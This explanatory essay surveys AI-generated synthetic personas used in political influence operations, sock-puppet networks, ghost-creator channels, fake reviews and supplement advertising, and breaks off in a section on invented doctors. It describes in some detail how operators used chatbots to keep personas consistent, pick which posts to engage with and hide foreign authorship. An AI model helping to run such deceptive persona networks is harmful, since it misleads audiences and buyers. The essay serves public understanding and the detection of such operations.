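# Persuasion by AI-generated people who do not exist

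## What is a synthetic persona, and how does it differ from a deepfake of a real person?

A synthetic persona is an invented person whom somebody passes off as real, using words, a face, a voice or video from an AI system. Jessica Foster is a recent example. In late November 2025, an Instagram account in that name began posting pictures of a blonde American soldier next to a fighter jet, in desert camouflage, and on a tarmac with President Donald Trump. Within four months it had more than a million followers. The US Army could find no record of Foster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026). Experts thought an image generator had probably made the pictures, and whoever runs the account did not answer questions.

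People usually take "deepfake" to mean a fake of a real person, such as a politician or actress, in a scene that never took place. The victim of such a fake is an identifiable person. As far as anyone has found, Foster has no real counterpart, and that changes who gets hurt, who can object, and how an outsider might discover the truth.

### The vocabulary

A *synthetic testimonial* is an AI-generated first-person account of an experience, credited to a person who does not exist. One of the Foster videos shows her in a helmet and tactical vest, with the caption "Best job in the world". A person may well have written the caption, but the soldier vouching for army life does not exist.

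A *digital replica* is an AI-made likeness of an identifiable real person, whether or not that person consented to it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes among its examples the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke and used AI to release his first song in over a decade.

*Deepfake* is the looser term. It comes from the username of a Reddit user who, in 2017, posted pornography with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. In everyday use it now means realistic AI media of a real person or event, such as the 2024 robocall that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary. The Copyright Office treats "deepfake" and "digital replica" as interchangeable, but the law professor Jennifer Rothman does not. Her *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) adds a category of "fictional deepfakes",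 whose subjects never existed, though this fits a little awkwardly with her working definition, which requires something that looks like an authentic recording "of that person". The EU's legal term is broader still.

Two older terms, *sockpuppet* and *astroturfing*, describe fake accounts and campaigns that may or may not use AI. A sockpuppet is an account run by someone who pretends to be a different, independent person. One example was "Jenna Abrams", supposedly an opinionated American on Twitter, whose posts came from an office in St Petersburg. Astroturfing is organised messaging that poses as the spontaneous views of many ordinary people. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, a study by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, describes a case from before the COP28 climate summit of 2023. A network of fake accounts on X promoted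 the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber, using AI-generated profile pictures so alike that several seemed to come from one prompt.

An *influence operation* is an organised, deceptive attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. DFRLab also describes a campaign of fake profiles that targeted politicians and ordinary users in the United States and Canada. Meta and OpenAI traced it to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and journalists then traced the money to Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs. A synthetic persona can be used in an influence operation, but it can also be used for other purposes. The Foster account sends its admirers to a site where they pay for more explicit pictures, and money may be the only motive.

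### Who is wronged

Rothman sorts fakes of people by whether the person depicted authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public into taking it for an authentic recording. An unauthorised fake wrongs the person depicted, and a deceptive one wrongs the audience, so a convincing fake of a senator made without permission wrongs both the senator and the audience.

A deepfake can wrong the person it depicts in various ways, several of which do not require anyone to be fooled. Rothman lists loss of control over one's own name and face, humiliation, and lost work. *Deepfakes at face value*, a philosophy article, holds that a deepfake can be wrong even if it does no harm, because its maker usurps the depicted person's authority over the image. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, add what they call illocutionary harm, the harm of being forced into speech one did not want to make.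 They illustrate it with a legend, which they note is almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. An aide objected that nobody would believe it. Johnson knew that, but he wanted to make the man deny it. On Rini and Cohen's account, having to issue the denial harms the opponent even if every listener believes him.

Jessica Foster cannot suffer these harms because she is invented and has no dignity to injure or income to lose. Only the people who believe in her can be wronged. Rothman makes the same point about fictional deepfakes, but still thinks the law should regulate the deceptive ones because they can harm the public in the same ways as deepfakes of real people.

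The person depicted in a deepfake is harmed by it, but she also has the strongest reason to notice it and is the best placed to expose it. She can refuse consent beforehand and complain afterwards. She can also deny that the deepfake is real, which gives the audience some evidence, though it is unfair that she has to. A synthetic persona such as Jessica Foster has none of these checks, because there is no real Jessica Foster to object.

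A synthetic persona also has no original to compare it with. A journalist who doubts a video of a senator can ask the senator or look for the source footage, but one who doubts an invented soldier has to check whether the traces a real person would leave are missing. Sam Gregory, who directs the video-advocacy group Witness, said of the Foster case that the images had no provenance and that there was "no history around her". Missing records are weaker evidence than a direct contradiction, and they help only when the persona has claimed something an institution would have recorded, such as military service or a degree. If the persona claims only to be a waitress with opinions, a fact-checker has almost nothing to check.

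People outside the audience may also have reason to object to a synthetic persona. Foster's pictures show her beside Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi, who are real people and appear there as digital replicas. An invented expert may claim a job at a real institute, which can then deny that she works there. Real performers may have a grievance if an AI company trained its invented actor on their work, an allegation that Rothman notes about the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood. These people and institutions can object to the persona's pictures, claimed job or training data, but none of them can say that the persona itself depicts them saying something they never said.

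A deepfake does have one advantage for the deceiver, because a fake Biden has Biden's authority from the start, while an invented person has to build authority from nothing.

### Real faces under invented names

Some cases fall between synthetic personas and deepfakes. In the summer of 2024, an X account in the name of Luna, supposedly a 32-year-old "MAGA Trump supporter" from Wisconsin, had nearly 30,000 followers. Its photographs showed Debbie Nederlof, a German optician and part-time model who lives in Trier and cannot vote in the United States. Polglase, Munsi and colleagues found 56 such accounts in *‘My identity is stolen’*, a CNN investigation with the non-profit Centre for Information Resilience. The accounts appeared to belong to one coordinated pro-Trump campaign. Some used pictures of 17 European influencers, and others had faces that looked AI-generated.

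In *Unmasking the fake MAGA accounts*, the Centre's own report, Strick describes how the operators edited campaign slogans onto the women's clothes. The lettering on one red cap revealed the editing, because the picture was a selfie and the letters should have appeared backwards. Some accounts accused others of stealing "their" photographs. Neither investigation established who was behind the network, or whether the aim was political or commercial.

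Nobody could deny being Luna, because Luna did not exist, but the pictures were of Nederlof, a real woman, and could be traced. Reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, helped lead the investigators to the women whose pictures had been used. Nederlof was furious and could also complain, though reporting fake profiles had done her little good in the past. Platforms told her there was "not enough proof that it's fake", and she recalled a single success, when a photographer friend threatened to sue over copyright. Demi Maric, a Dutch student whose pictures appeared on another of the accounts, said an earlier impostor's swindle had pulled her into an American lawsuit.

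X's rules, as CNN quoted them, already prohibited both impersonation and posing "as someone who doesn't exist" to mislead. But 15 of the 56 accounts carried the blue check mark that X gives to paying subscribers, and X removed most of the network only after the press took an interest.

| Case | Wrongs the person depicted? | Wrongs the audience? | Who can object or deny? | Is there an original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
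| Deepfake of a real person, without consent | Yes | Yes, if it deceives | The person depicted | Yes |
| Digital replica with consent, passed off as authentic | No | Yes | The person depicted, who has little reason to | Yes |
| Stolen photographs under a new name | Yes | Yes | The person in the photographs, if she finds out | Yes, the photographs |
| Wholly invented person | There is none | Yes | Third parties only | No |

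An operator who replaces the stolen photographs with generated ones moves from the third row to the fourth. The posts and followers can stay the same, but the photographs no longer show the woman in Trier, or any other real person a reporter could telephone.

### Five parts to play

Since invented people have no reputation to trade on, their hold over an audience comes largely from the part they play.

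Witnesses persuade people partly by having been present at events their listeners missed. Foster's pictures showed her beside Trump on the first day of the American strikes on Iran. Gregory thought this closeness to power and to the day's events set her apart from the many other beautiful women online, real or not.

A peer is persuasive because people assume that if someone like them has come to a view, it is probably reasonable for them to hold it too. One of the 2024 accounts introduced itself as "just a normal girl who will vote for Trump", and the stolen snapshots of dogs, cafés and make-up routines were also meant to make the accounts seem like peers.

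Experts get deference because most listeners cannot check the substance of what they say and go by the credentials instead.

A persona in a crowd hardly needs to be convincing, because the persuasive force comes from the number of people who seem to agree. The 56 accounts reposted one another and used near-identical wording, which made their opinions look more common than they were.

A friend or partner persuades through attachment that builds over time, so that when a request comes, the target would hate to disappoint the person making it. The Foster page on the subscription site Fanvue includes a promise to answer every message, "since i am not a robot", but on Instagram one follower asked why she never replied.

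The parts combine easily. Foster is a witness to great events, a fellow patriot and, for a fee, something like a girlfriend.

### From Jenna Abrams to Jessica Foster

People were inventing commentators before generative AI. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg funded by the Russian government, created one called Jenna Abrams. The Daily Beast exposed the account in November 2017, after congressional investigators working with social-media companies had confirmed that it was fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported that it was one of more than 2,750 accounts on a list released by House Democrats. It was among the most successful, with about 70,000 followers, and numerous outlets had picked up its false claim that CNN broadcast pornography in place of a travel programme.

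Xia, Lukito and colleagues (2019), in *Disinformation, performed*, read 2,894 of the account's tweets and its 45 blog posts to see how the team had done it. They distinguish two skills. The first was performing authenticity, which meant presenting Abrams as a likeable young woman with a consistent character across Twitter, a blog and several other platforms. The second was cultural competence, a command of the grievances and references that American conservatives share. Both skills took time to develop, and while the early tweets drew almost no response, later ones averaged as many as 700 likes. The team did all of this by hand, writing in a foreign language about a country they had to study.

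The face was the first part of a fake persona that software generated. In 2019 a LinkedIn user called Katie Jones claimed to be a Russia specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Satter (2019) reported in *Experts*, an Associated Press article, that neither the think tank nor the university she named had any record of her. Specialists who examined the portrait pointed to smudges on the cheek and a glow around the hair, and concluded that it came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one program produces faces and a second compares them with real photographs, until the second classifies the generated faces as real.

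Jones had only 52 connections, but they included a deputy assistant secretary of state and the economist Paul Winfree, then under consideration for the Federal Reserve Board. Winfree told the AP that he accepted every request he got. Each acceptance made the profile look more credible to the next person, until it reached Keir Giles, a Russia expert in London, who thought he should have heard of her. Outside experts suspected a state intelligence service, but nobody proved it. NATO StratCom COE (2019), a research centre on strategic communications, said the profile might have been a test run or a joke.

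Also in 2019, the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist began showing a new GAN-generated face each time the page was refreshed, and DFRLab describes it as the preferred source of portraits for sockpuppets. Users could not choose the face, and the glasses, earrings and backgrounds often came out wrong. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a written description, removed most of those limits over the next few years. An operator could describe a particular kind of person in a particular place, then generate variations. Some operators were still careless. Fake accounts that attacked Moldova's pro-European government used portraits from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with the generator's watermark still in the corner, and accounts in the STOIC network repeatedly used portraits of what was plainly the same man.

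After ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, an operator could also produce fluent posts in any voice without hiring a fluent writer. Writing such posts was a large part of what the Abrams team had spent years learning to do. The pro-Trump accounts of 2024 still made frequent mistakes in English that a language model would seldom have made. Investigators read those mistakes as a possible sign of foreign authorship.

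Realistic video came last, and by late 2025 generators could keep one invented face consistent across many clips and place it next to real public figures. The results were still flawed. Foster's uniforms marked her variously as a staff sergeant, a Ranger school graduate and a one-star general, and one picture showed her addressing a "Border of Peace Conference". In the more than 100,000 comments under her posts, some people called her a fake, but many more sent hearts or cheered her on. Abrams had needed a team and more than two years to reach about 70,000 people. Foster passed a million in four months, although she was on a different platform and attracted people largely with her looks, whereas Abrams had attracted them with opinions.

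## Who uses invented people in politics, and how are they run?

Governments, government contractors, businesses that depend on advertising revenue, and many unidentified operators run invented people in politics. Operators are hard to identify partly because few outsiders see a whole operation. An AI company can read what a customer typed into its chatbot, but it has to search the web to find out what the customer did with the answer. Some customers divide the work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. A platform has the accounts' login records, while journalists and research firms mostly have only the posts.

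The cases that become public are also unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations, hacking, fraud and other misuse of the company's Claude models, comes with a warning that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical.

### Personas for hire

In April 2025 Anthropic announced that it had banned a customer who ran invented people as a business. The customer used more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook to promote the political messages of clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls this "influence-as-a-service".

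The operator gave each account a persona whose political leaning suited the clients' interests. Claude helped keep the personas consistent across platforms and wrote their comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for separate image generators and assessed the resulting pictures. The operator used Claude to decide whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post.

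Anthropic considered those decisions the most novel part of the case. At the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind Jenna Abrams, staff had to read the feed and decide when to engage, which limited how many convincing accounts they could run. Having a model decide removes much of that limit. It may also make the accounts more convincing, since the model can choose to ignore most posts, as real people do.

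A cruder network on Telegram used personas that replied to posts indiscriminately. In late 2024 Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, found more than 500 accounts posing as ordinary people, such as Americans on the southern border and Arab immigrants to the United States, who all took a pro-Russian line. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) reports that when a channel about Latin American migration shared a video of a Peruvian policeman dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den, the accounts posted 28 indignant messages within minutes. Many were about the American government's priorities and some were about Ukraine. The accounts also left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and American immigration policy under a skincare advertisement. Some profiles even published the prompt that had produced their replies. Channel administrators deleted posts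 and banned accounts, and one Russian user complained of being "so fed up with the bots".

The personas in Anthropic's case were more discreet. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. The number of accounts is weak evidence of influence because it counts contacts, and someone who gets a like from a stranger may never look at who sent it. Anthropic thought the operator was trying to promote moderate political views over a long period rather than go viral. The messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm that any client was a state.

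OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese operation probably run by a social-media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The team posed as Americans who blamed data centres for rising electricity costs. It also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and had ChatGPT write messages from them to a YouTuber. The messages urged that a former Chinese police officer living in America should speak about the failures of American policy. The team was using invented people to try to influence a real person who had his own audience.

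### Three hundred pro-Trump avatars

The largest recent American case has no known operator. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* reprints an investigation by The New York Times, which began tracking AI-generated supporters of Donald Trump in January 2026 and found at least 304 TikTok accounts that featured them. In three of the videos, a blonde woman at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each tell viewers that if they support Trump, they have just made a friend. All three videos have the same caption, including a missing space after a comma.

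The same characters appeared on many accounts. They included a woman in a wheelchair, a blonde in braids on a farm at sunset, and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat. AI generated the people in the videos, but the captions were full of mistakes such as "presidont", which suggests that a person typed them. One avatar had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts, on 15 January, and an American one the next day. She gained more than 51,000 followers, and Trump reposted her unfounded claims about California's governor.

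Another account changed its avatar's appearance six times in 37 videos, turning her hair blonde and her eyes blue. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who co-directs a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, thought some operators might be adjusting the avatars to suit particular audiences. They may also have been testing which faces drew the most views. Either way, they can't have worried much about regular followers noticing. A viewer scrolling through TikTok may see an avatar once, for a few seconds, whereas Jenna Abrams had to stay consistent because people followed her for years.

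Each post probably cost $1 to $3 to generate, according to Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, a start-up that deploys synthetic influencers for advertisers. Lakhani sells this kind of work, so he has a reason to make it sound cheap, and his estimate appears to leave out the labour of running the accounts. At that rate, if all 304 accounts had posted 37 videos each, the videos would have cost roughly $11,000 to $34,000. In its advertising, Doublespeed compares one person using its system with a 30-person creative team and puts the cost at a tenth of the team's $40,000. Lakhani said the company had turned down political campaigns, including Democratic and Republican ones, but that plenty of competitors had not.

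Writing the text for such work does not seem to require the best models either. The influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

Several of the TikTok accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Bots may have inflated those numbers, but researchers who read the comments thought many users took the avatars for real people.

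TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that spammers ran them to collect engagement, and said it was removing them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches the public about AI, thought whoever ran the accounts was trying to "give an illusion of a consensus".

TikTok and Yoon disagree less than they seem to, because a spammer who wants clicks from conservatives and a propagandist who wants Trump to look popular would post much the same videos. Both would leave the impression that Yoon describes. TikTok can better judge who ran the accounts because it has technical records that outsiders lack. But it was judging its own platform, and spam is less embarrassing than a covert political campaign. Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar network on the left, which is some evidence of a political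 motive, though a spammer who had found a responsive audience would also have kept targeting it. The Republican National Committee said it had nothing to do with the accounts.

### Real actors, invented commentators

A group of YouTube channels is a clearer example of a commercial operator. Their hosts, with names such as "William" and "Omar", looked like independent commentators and delivered outraged monologues about Democratic politicians from their kitchens and living rooms. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, an investigation for the news site Semafor, Tani (2026) found that the hosts were real people reading scripts that a language model appeared to have written or helped to write. William's profile claimed that he was married to the host of another channel, "Victoria Foster". The actor who played him told Tani that he was a paid spokesman hired through a broker and did not know who was paying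 him.

Tani linked most of the channels to Virelox, a company whose founder, Caleb Chan, had boasted online of running hundreds of such "ghost creators". Chan told Semafor that Virelox was an independent publisher that took no money from campaigns and used no deepfake avatars. The network had collected more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, found no sign that the commenters were fake.

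A host called "Felmon" changed political sides, which suggests that the motive was money. He first appeared on a channel that attacked Trump. That channel went quiet in May 2026, when fewer of its videos were catching on, and a few weeks later the same bearded man appeared on a pro-Trump channel to attack Democrats. Virelox denied any connection with the second channel. Whoever employed him, a business following its audience is more likely to have made that switch than a committed propagandist.

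One Virelox advertisement offered hosts $26 a video, roughly nine to 26 times Lakhani's estimate for an avatar. The extra money buys a face and voice without AI artefacts, and Riddance thought the purpose was to avoid YouTube's AI labels. William is still a synthetic persona, because he is an invented man whose words apparently come from AI, but inspecting his face would not reveal this. Unlike Debbie Nederlof, whose stolen photographs were used for "Luna", the actor who plays William agreed to be filmed and has little reason to complain. Tani and Massara (2026) reported in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* that YouTube closed 20 channels for spam after Semafor's article.

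Other businesses sell something similar but make up even less. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some political efforts hire firms that pay little-known creators small sums for large numbers of nearly identical posts. One woman made dozens of videos promoting Tom Steyer in California's primary, and a few weeks later complained on a different account about the cost of living "here in Michigan". In Canada, actors have read AI-generated scripts about western separatism. Aengus Bridgman, who directs the Media Ecosystem Observatory, told Global News that he thought the main aim was to make money from clicks, though states sometimes produce similar videos.

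Investigators often can't tell whether invented people are run for a state or for money. In the Graphika report *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) described more than 150 accounts and channels on which a recurring cast of AI-generated pundits discussed world affairs. One pundit appeared on 154 channels, so often that social-media users had made a meme of him. The pundits regularly criticised the West and favoured China, which might point to a state. They also talked about gold, silver and investing, popular subjects among people who make videos for advertising money. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that they were working together, but thought that money might explain some of the channels.

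### An institute and its borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community", gave a street address in Israel, and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of users, very probably in Russia, who had been using ChatGPT to promote the institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and showed her photograph. One of the real authors is Kate Hooper, so somebody may have mixed up the names.

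The main product was a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia and marked down Western countries. The index needed an institute behind it because a stranger on X who ranks countries by sovereignty looks like a crank, while an institute has some chance of being cited.

The invented people had supporting roles. Accounts that looked like ordinary users posted little except links to the institute's articles. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the operators often used AI-generated personas, with profile photographs and videos of the personas speaking to the camera. Meta, which acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to place papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

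ChatGPT wrote the social-media posts, mostly in English, with instructions to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. The website, which ChatGPT did not write, still had such signs. One article there referred to Germany's "traffic-light" government, named after the colours of its three parties, as "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

The borrowed experts gave the institute prestige, but they could also disown it. At least three were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and none of them had heard of the institute. The institute's website claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The institute published an angry statement that disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented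 the institute at conferences, but could not work out how they were connected to the users in Russia.

Most of the campaign's posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of level three on the Breakout Scale, which is used to compare influence operations by how far their messages spread. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, published the scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020.

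| Level | How far the message has travelled |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform and does not spread beyond the community where the operators posted it |
| 2 | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms and spreads among real users there |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside the platforms pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
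| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

One of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy, reached only level one on the scale. A campaign's level depends heavily on who passes its message on, so one famous person can raise it more than thousands of unknown people. Trump's repost of an AI-generated supporter is the sort of event that belongs at level five, even if the people who made her were only spammers. A high level does not mean that anyone changed their mind, which takes an experiment to establish.

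### Seven journalists and a dozen outlets

An invented journalist can reach a publication's readers if an editor accepts an article. Iranian operators seem to have adopted this method after trying simpler ones. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a probably Iranian operation that generated short comments in English and Spanish for X accounts whose supposed owners lived in the countries they commented on.

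OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a more ambitious operation called "Bogus Bylines". Its operators posed as seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names, counting republished ones, in roughly a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized publications on international affairs, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI traced the users to Iran but did not name the people or organisation responsible.

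The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors and draft reports on their own progress. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The articles had a better chance of reaching people, since one of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, though its total following is a poor guide to how many people read the Iranian pieces.

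Publishing an article gives its author some of the publication's credibility, and readers may assume that somebody has checked who the author is. The operators therefore needed to convince only a few editors, and they could do it in writing. OpenAI found that the campaigns in its October report that targeted established media appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social-media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

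In a suspected American case from April 2026, an invented reporter called "Michael Chen" emailed a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, to ask for written answers for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen was a bot after finding no trace of a reporter by that name connected with his publication. It also alleged links between Chen's publication and a political consultancy that works for a campaign group associated with OpenAI. If Chen was a bot, the lawyer's answers could have made a fake reporter's article more credible.

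The same OpenAI report from October covers a Russian operation in Latin America that worked through the Social Research Center, which said it studied the Indian diaspora in the region. The operators appear to have controlled the centre through an invented manager called "Mia Clark". The centre's employees were real people living in Latin America who carried out real research and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians. Their research gave the centre original material, so the operators did not have to copy articles as the Burke Institute had.

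OpenAI rated this operation at level five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Mia Clark was only part of the reason for that rating. The operators also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI said that both the Russian and the Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

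### Large output, small audiences

Most operations that use invented people publish a lot but reach few real people. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes several AI-enabled campaigns that relied on mass-produced, provocative posts and got minimal engagement. Nimmo gave a reason in a 2024 NPR interview carried by LAist, saying that operators still struggled without a credible way to put their content in front of people. AI makes personas easy to create, but each one starts with no followers, and a hundred others from the same operator may have none either.

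The exceptions mostly reached people beyond their own followers. The Iranian journalists reached readers through real publications, and the president reposted the avatar that made claims about California's governor. The YouTube commentators depended on a recommendation system that shows people videos from channels they have never followed, which can bring in a very large number of views. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes 26 channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. Together the channels had almost 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views.

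Not all of those views were of invented people. Only five of the channels used AI-generated news anchors, and one channel accounted for more than a billion of the views. The total also includes every view since each channel began, the oldest in 2007, and DFRLab suspected that operators had switched some established channels to AI content only in 2025.

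## Who uses invented customers, experts and partners to make money?

YouTube channels that attract viewers with invented news anchors usually earn their money from advertisers. Other operators use invented people to sell directly to the public, offering supplements, home repairs or chats with attractive strangers. These sellers include supplement brands, freelance video makers who work on commission, companies that want to rank higher in Google's results, a Chinese app studio and the crime syndicates behind romance fraud.

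Sellers use invented customers to describe experience with a product, invented experts to present credentials, and invented partners to offer affection. A sceptical buyer can in principle check all three, but some checks take much more work than others, and sellers have found ways around several.

### Customers who never bought anything

*GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) describes a TikTok account, WellWithHer, that uses AI-generated women to promote an app called Enzo. One post opens with a selfie of a woman weeping in bed. According to the text on the picture, she had hidden her weight-loss injections from her sister for six months. The next picture shows a phone with a long message from "Sis", who has found the injection pens and is proud of her. Below it is a reminder from Enzo that her next dose is due. Another AI-generated woman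 on the account is a mother who cries in her office cubicle over a kind text from her daughter. Neither message praises the app, and Enzo appears only at the end of a story that people with the same secret may find hard to scroll past.

Harry Chang, a content creator from New Zealand, explained in a YouTube tutorial how he had made a video promoting the supplement brand Rosabella with a "Nigerian secret" for cleaning the liver. According to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, he copied the script from another account and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the product. He then generated two Black women, one speaking on a stage and the other pointing up at her, and picked a voice from a collection that included "Sad Black Woman in Car". The video got 1.3 million views on TikTok. Chang claimed in the tutorial's title that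 it had earned him $67,420, but he had a reason to exaggerate because a large number attracts viewers.

Chang likes selling health products to older people, and he matches the speaker's age to the buyer's. For a 50-year-old customer, he advises, "make your avatar 50 years old". Kaur's *Your Wife Won’t Recognise You* describes other supplement advertisements, which The New York Times investigated in July 2026. In them, women who looked like ordinary wellness influencers showed the effects of taking beetroot on "Day 1", "Day 50" and "Day 77". A real customer would have needed 77 days to make that video. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*, a summary of the same investigation, mentions an older woman with an autoimmune condition who bought a Rosabella supplement.

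Video makers like Chang earn a commission when viewers buy through their links. Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, boasted of paying creators more than $400,000 in one month, and a job advertisement asked for someone who could produce ten AI videos a day. Paying outsiders on commission also makes it easier for a brand to deny responsibility for their videos. In February 2026 Humann, which sells competing beetroot products, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, alleging that Rosabella had coached creators in a private online group to make AI advertisements with false health claims. Ambrosia replied that Humann had alleged no facts showing that Ambrosia had induced or materially contributed to the creators' conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it used no AI-generated accounts to promote its products, which is hard to reconcile with the job advertisement.

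A buyer has no public record to check whether a customer took beetroot for 50 days. But a buyer who realises that the customer is AI-generated knows the testimonial is false. A vice-president of the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, said in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that an avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits". For the same reason, Protzmann (2026) argues in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* that an "AI-generated" label, which New York now requires for such performers, cannot fix an endorsement that implies real experience.

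### Counting the fake reviews

Written reviews need little persona, often just a name and a star rating. American law forbids sellers to fake them. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) describes how Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, ran 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products through its detector. The software classed 909, or 3%, as AI-written with high confidence. Of those, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written reviews.

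This estimate covers reviews written by AI, and the number of invented customers may be quite different. Spero concedes that some reviewers may be real customers who wanted help writing. Amazon had marked 93% of the AI-written reviews "Verified Purchase", so either most of these reviewers bought the product or sellers found a way to get the badge. If most were real buyers, AI-written reviews from invented customers make up far less than 3% of the sample. The detector may also have missed some AI text, and the count leaves out fakes written by people. Reading the reviews more closely would not help much, since *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor language models could tell AI-written fakes from real reviews.

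In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for AI's influence without classifying individual reviews. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared the days before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. Trustpilot links verified reviews to a confirmed transaction or experience, while unverified ones face fewer checks. If businesses were using AI to fake reviews, a better or cheaper model should have changed the unverified reviews more.

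In the week after these events, ratings in unverified reviews fell relative to verified ones, with more one-star reviews and fewer five-star ones. The effect was modest and came from new models, and there was little sign that price cuts mattered. Lerman and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that businesses were using AI to attack their competitors. The AI reviews on Amazon were glowing instead, but Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and its filters may catch self-praise more easily than attacks. Some real customers may also have used the new models to write up genuine complaints. The method cannot measure what share of reviews AI writes. If the explanation is right, some invented customers are used to attack products, which harms the businesses that sell them as well as the people who read the reviews.

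### Doctors who are on no register

Humann also alleges in its lawsuit that all or nearly all the "doctors" in the Rosabella videos it cites are fictitious. Unlike a customer describing her own experience, a doctor can tell viewers what results to expect.

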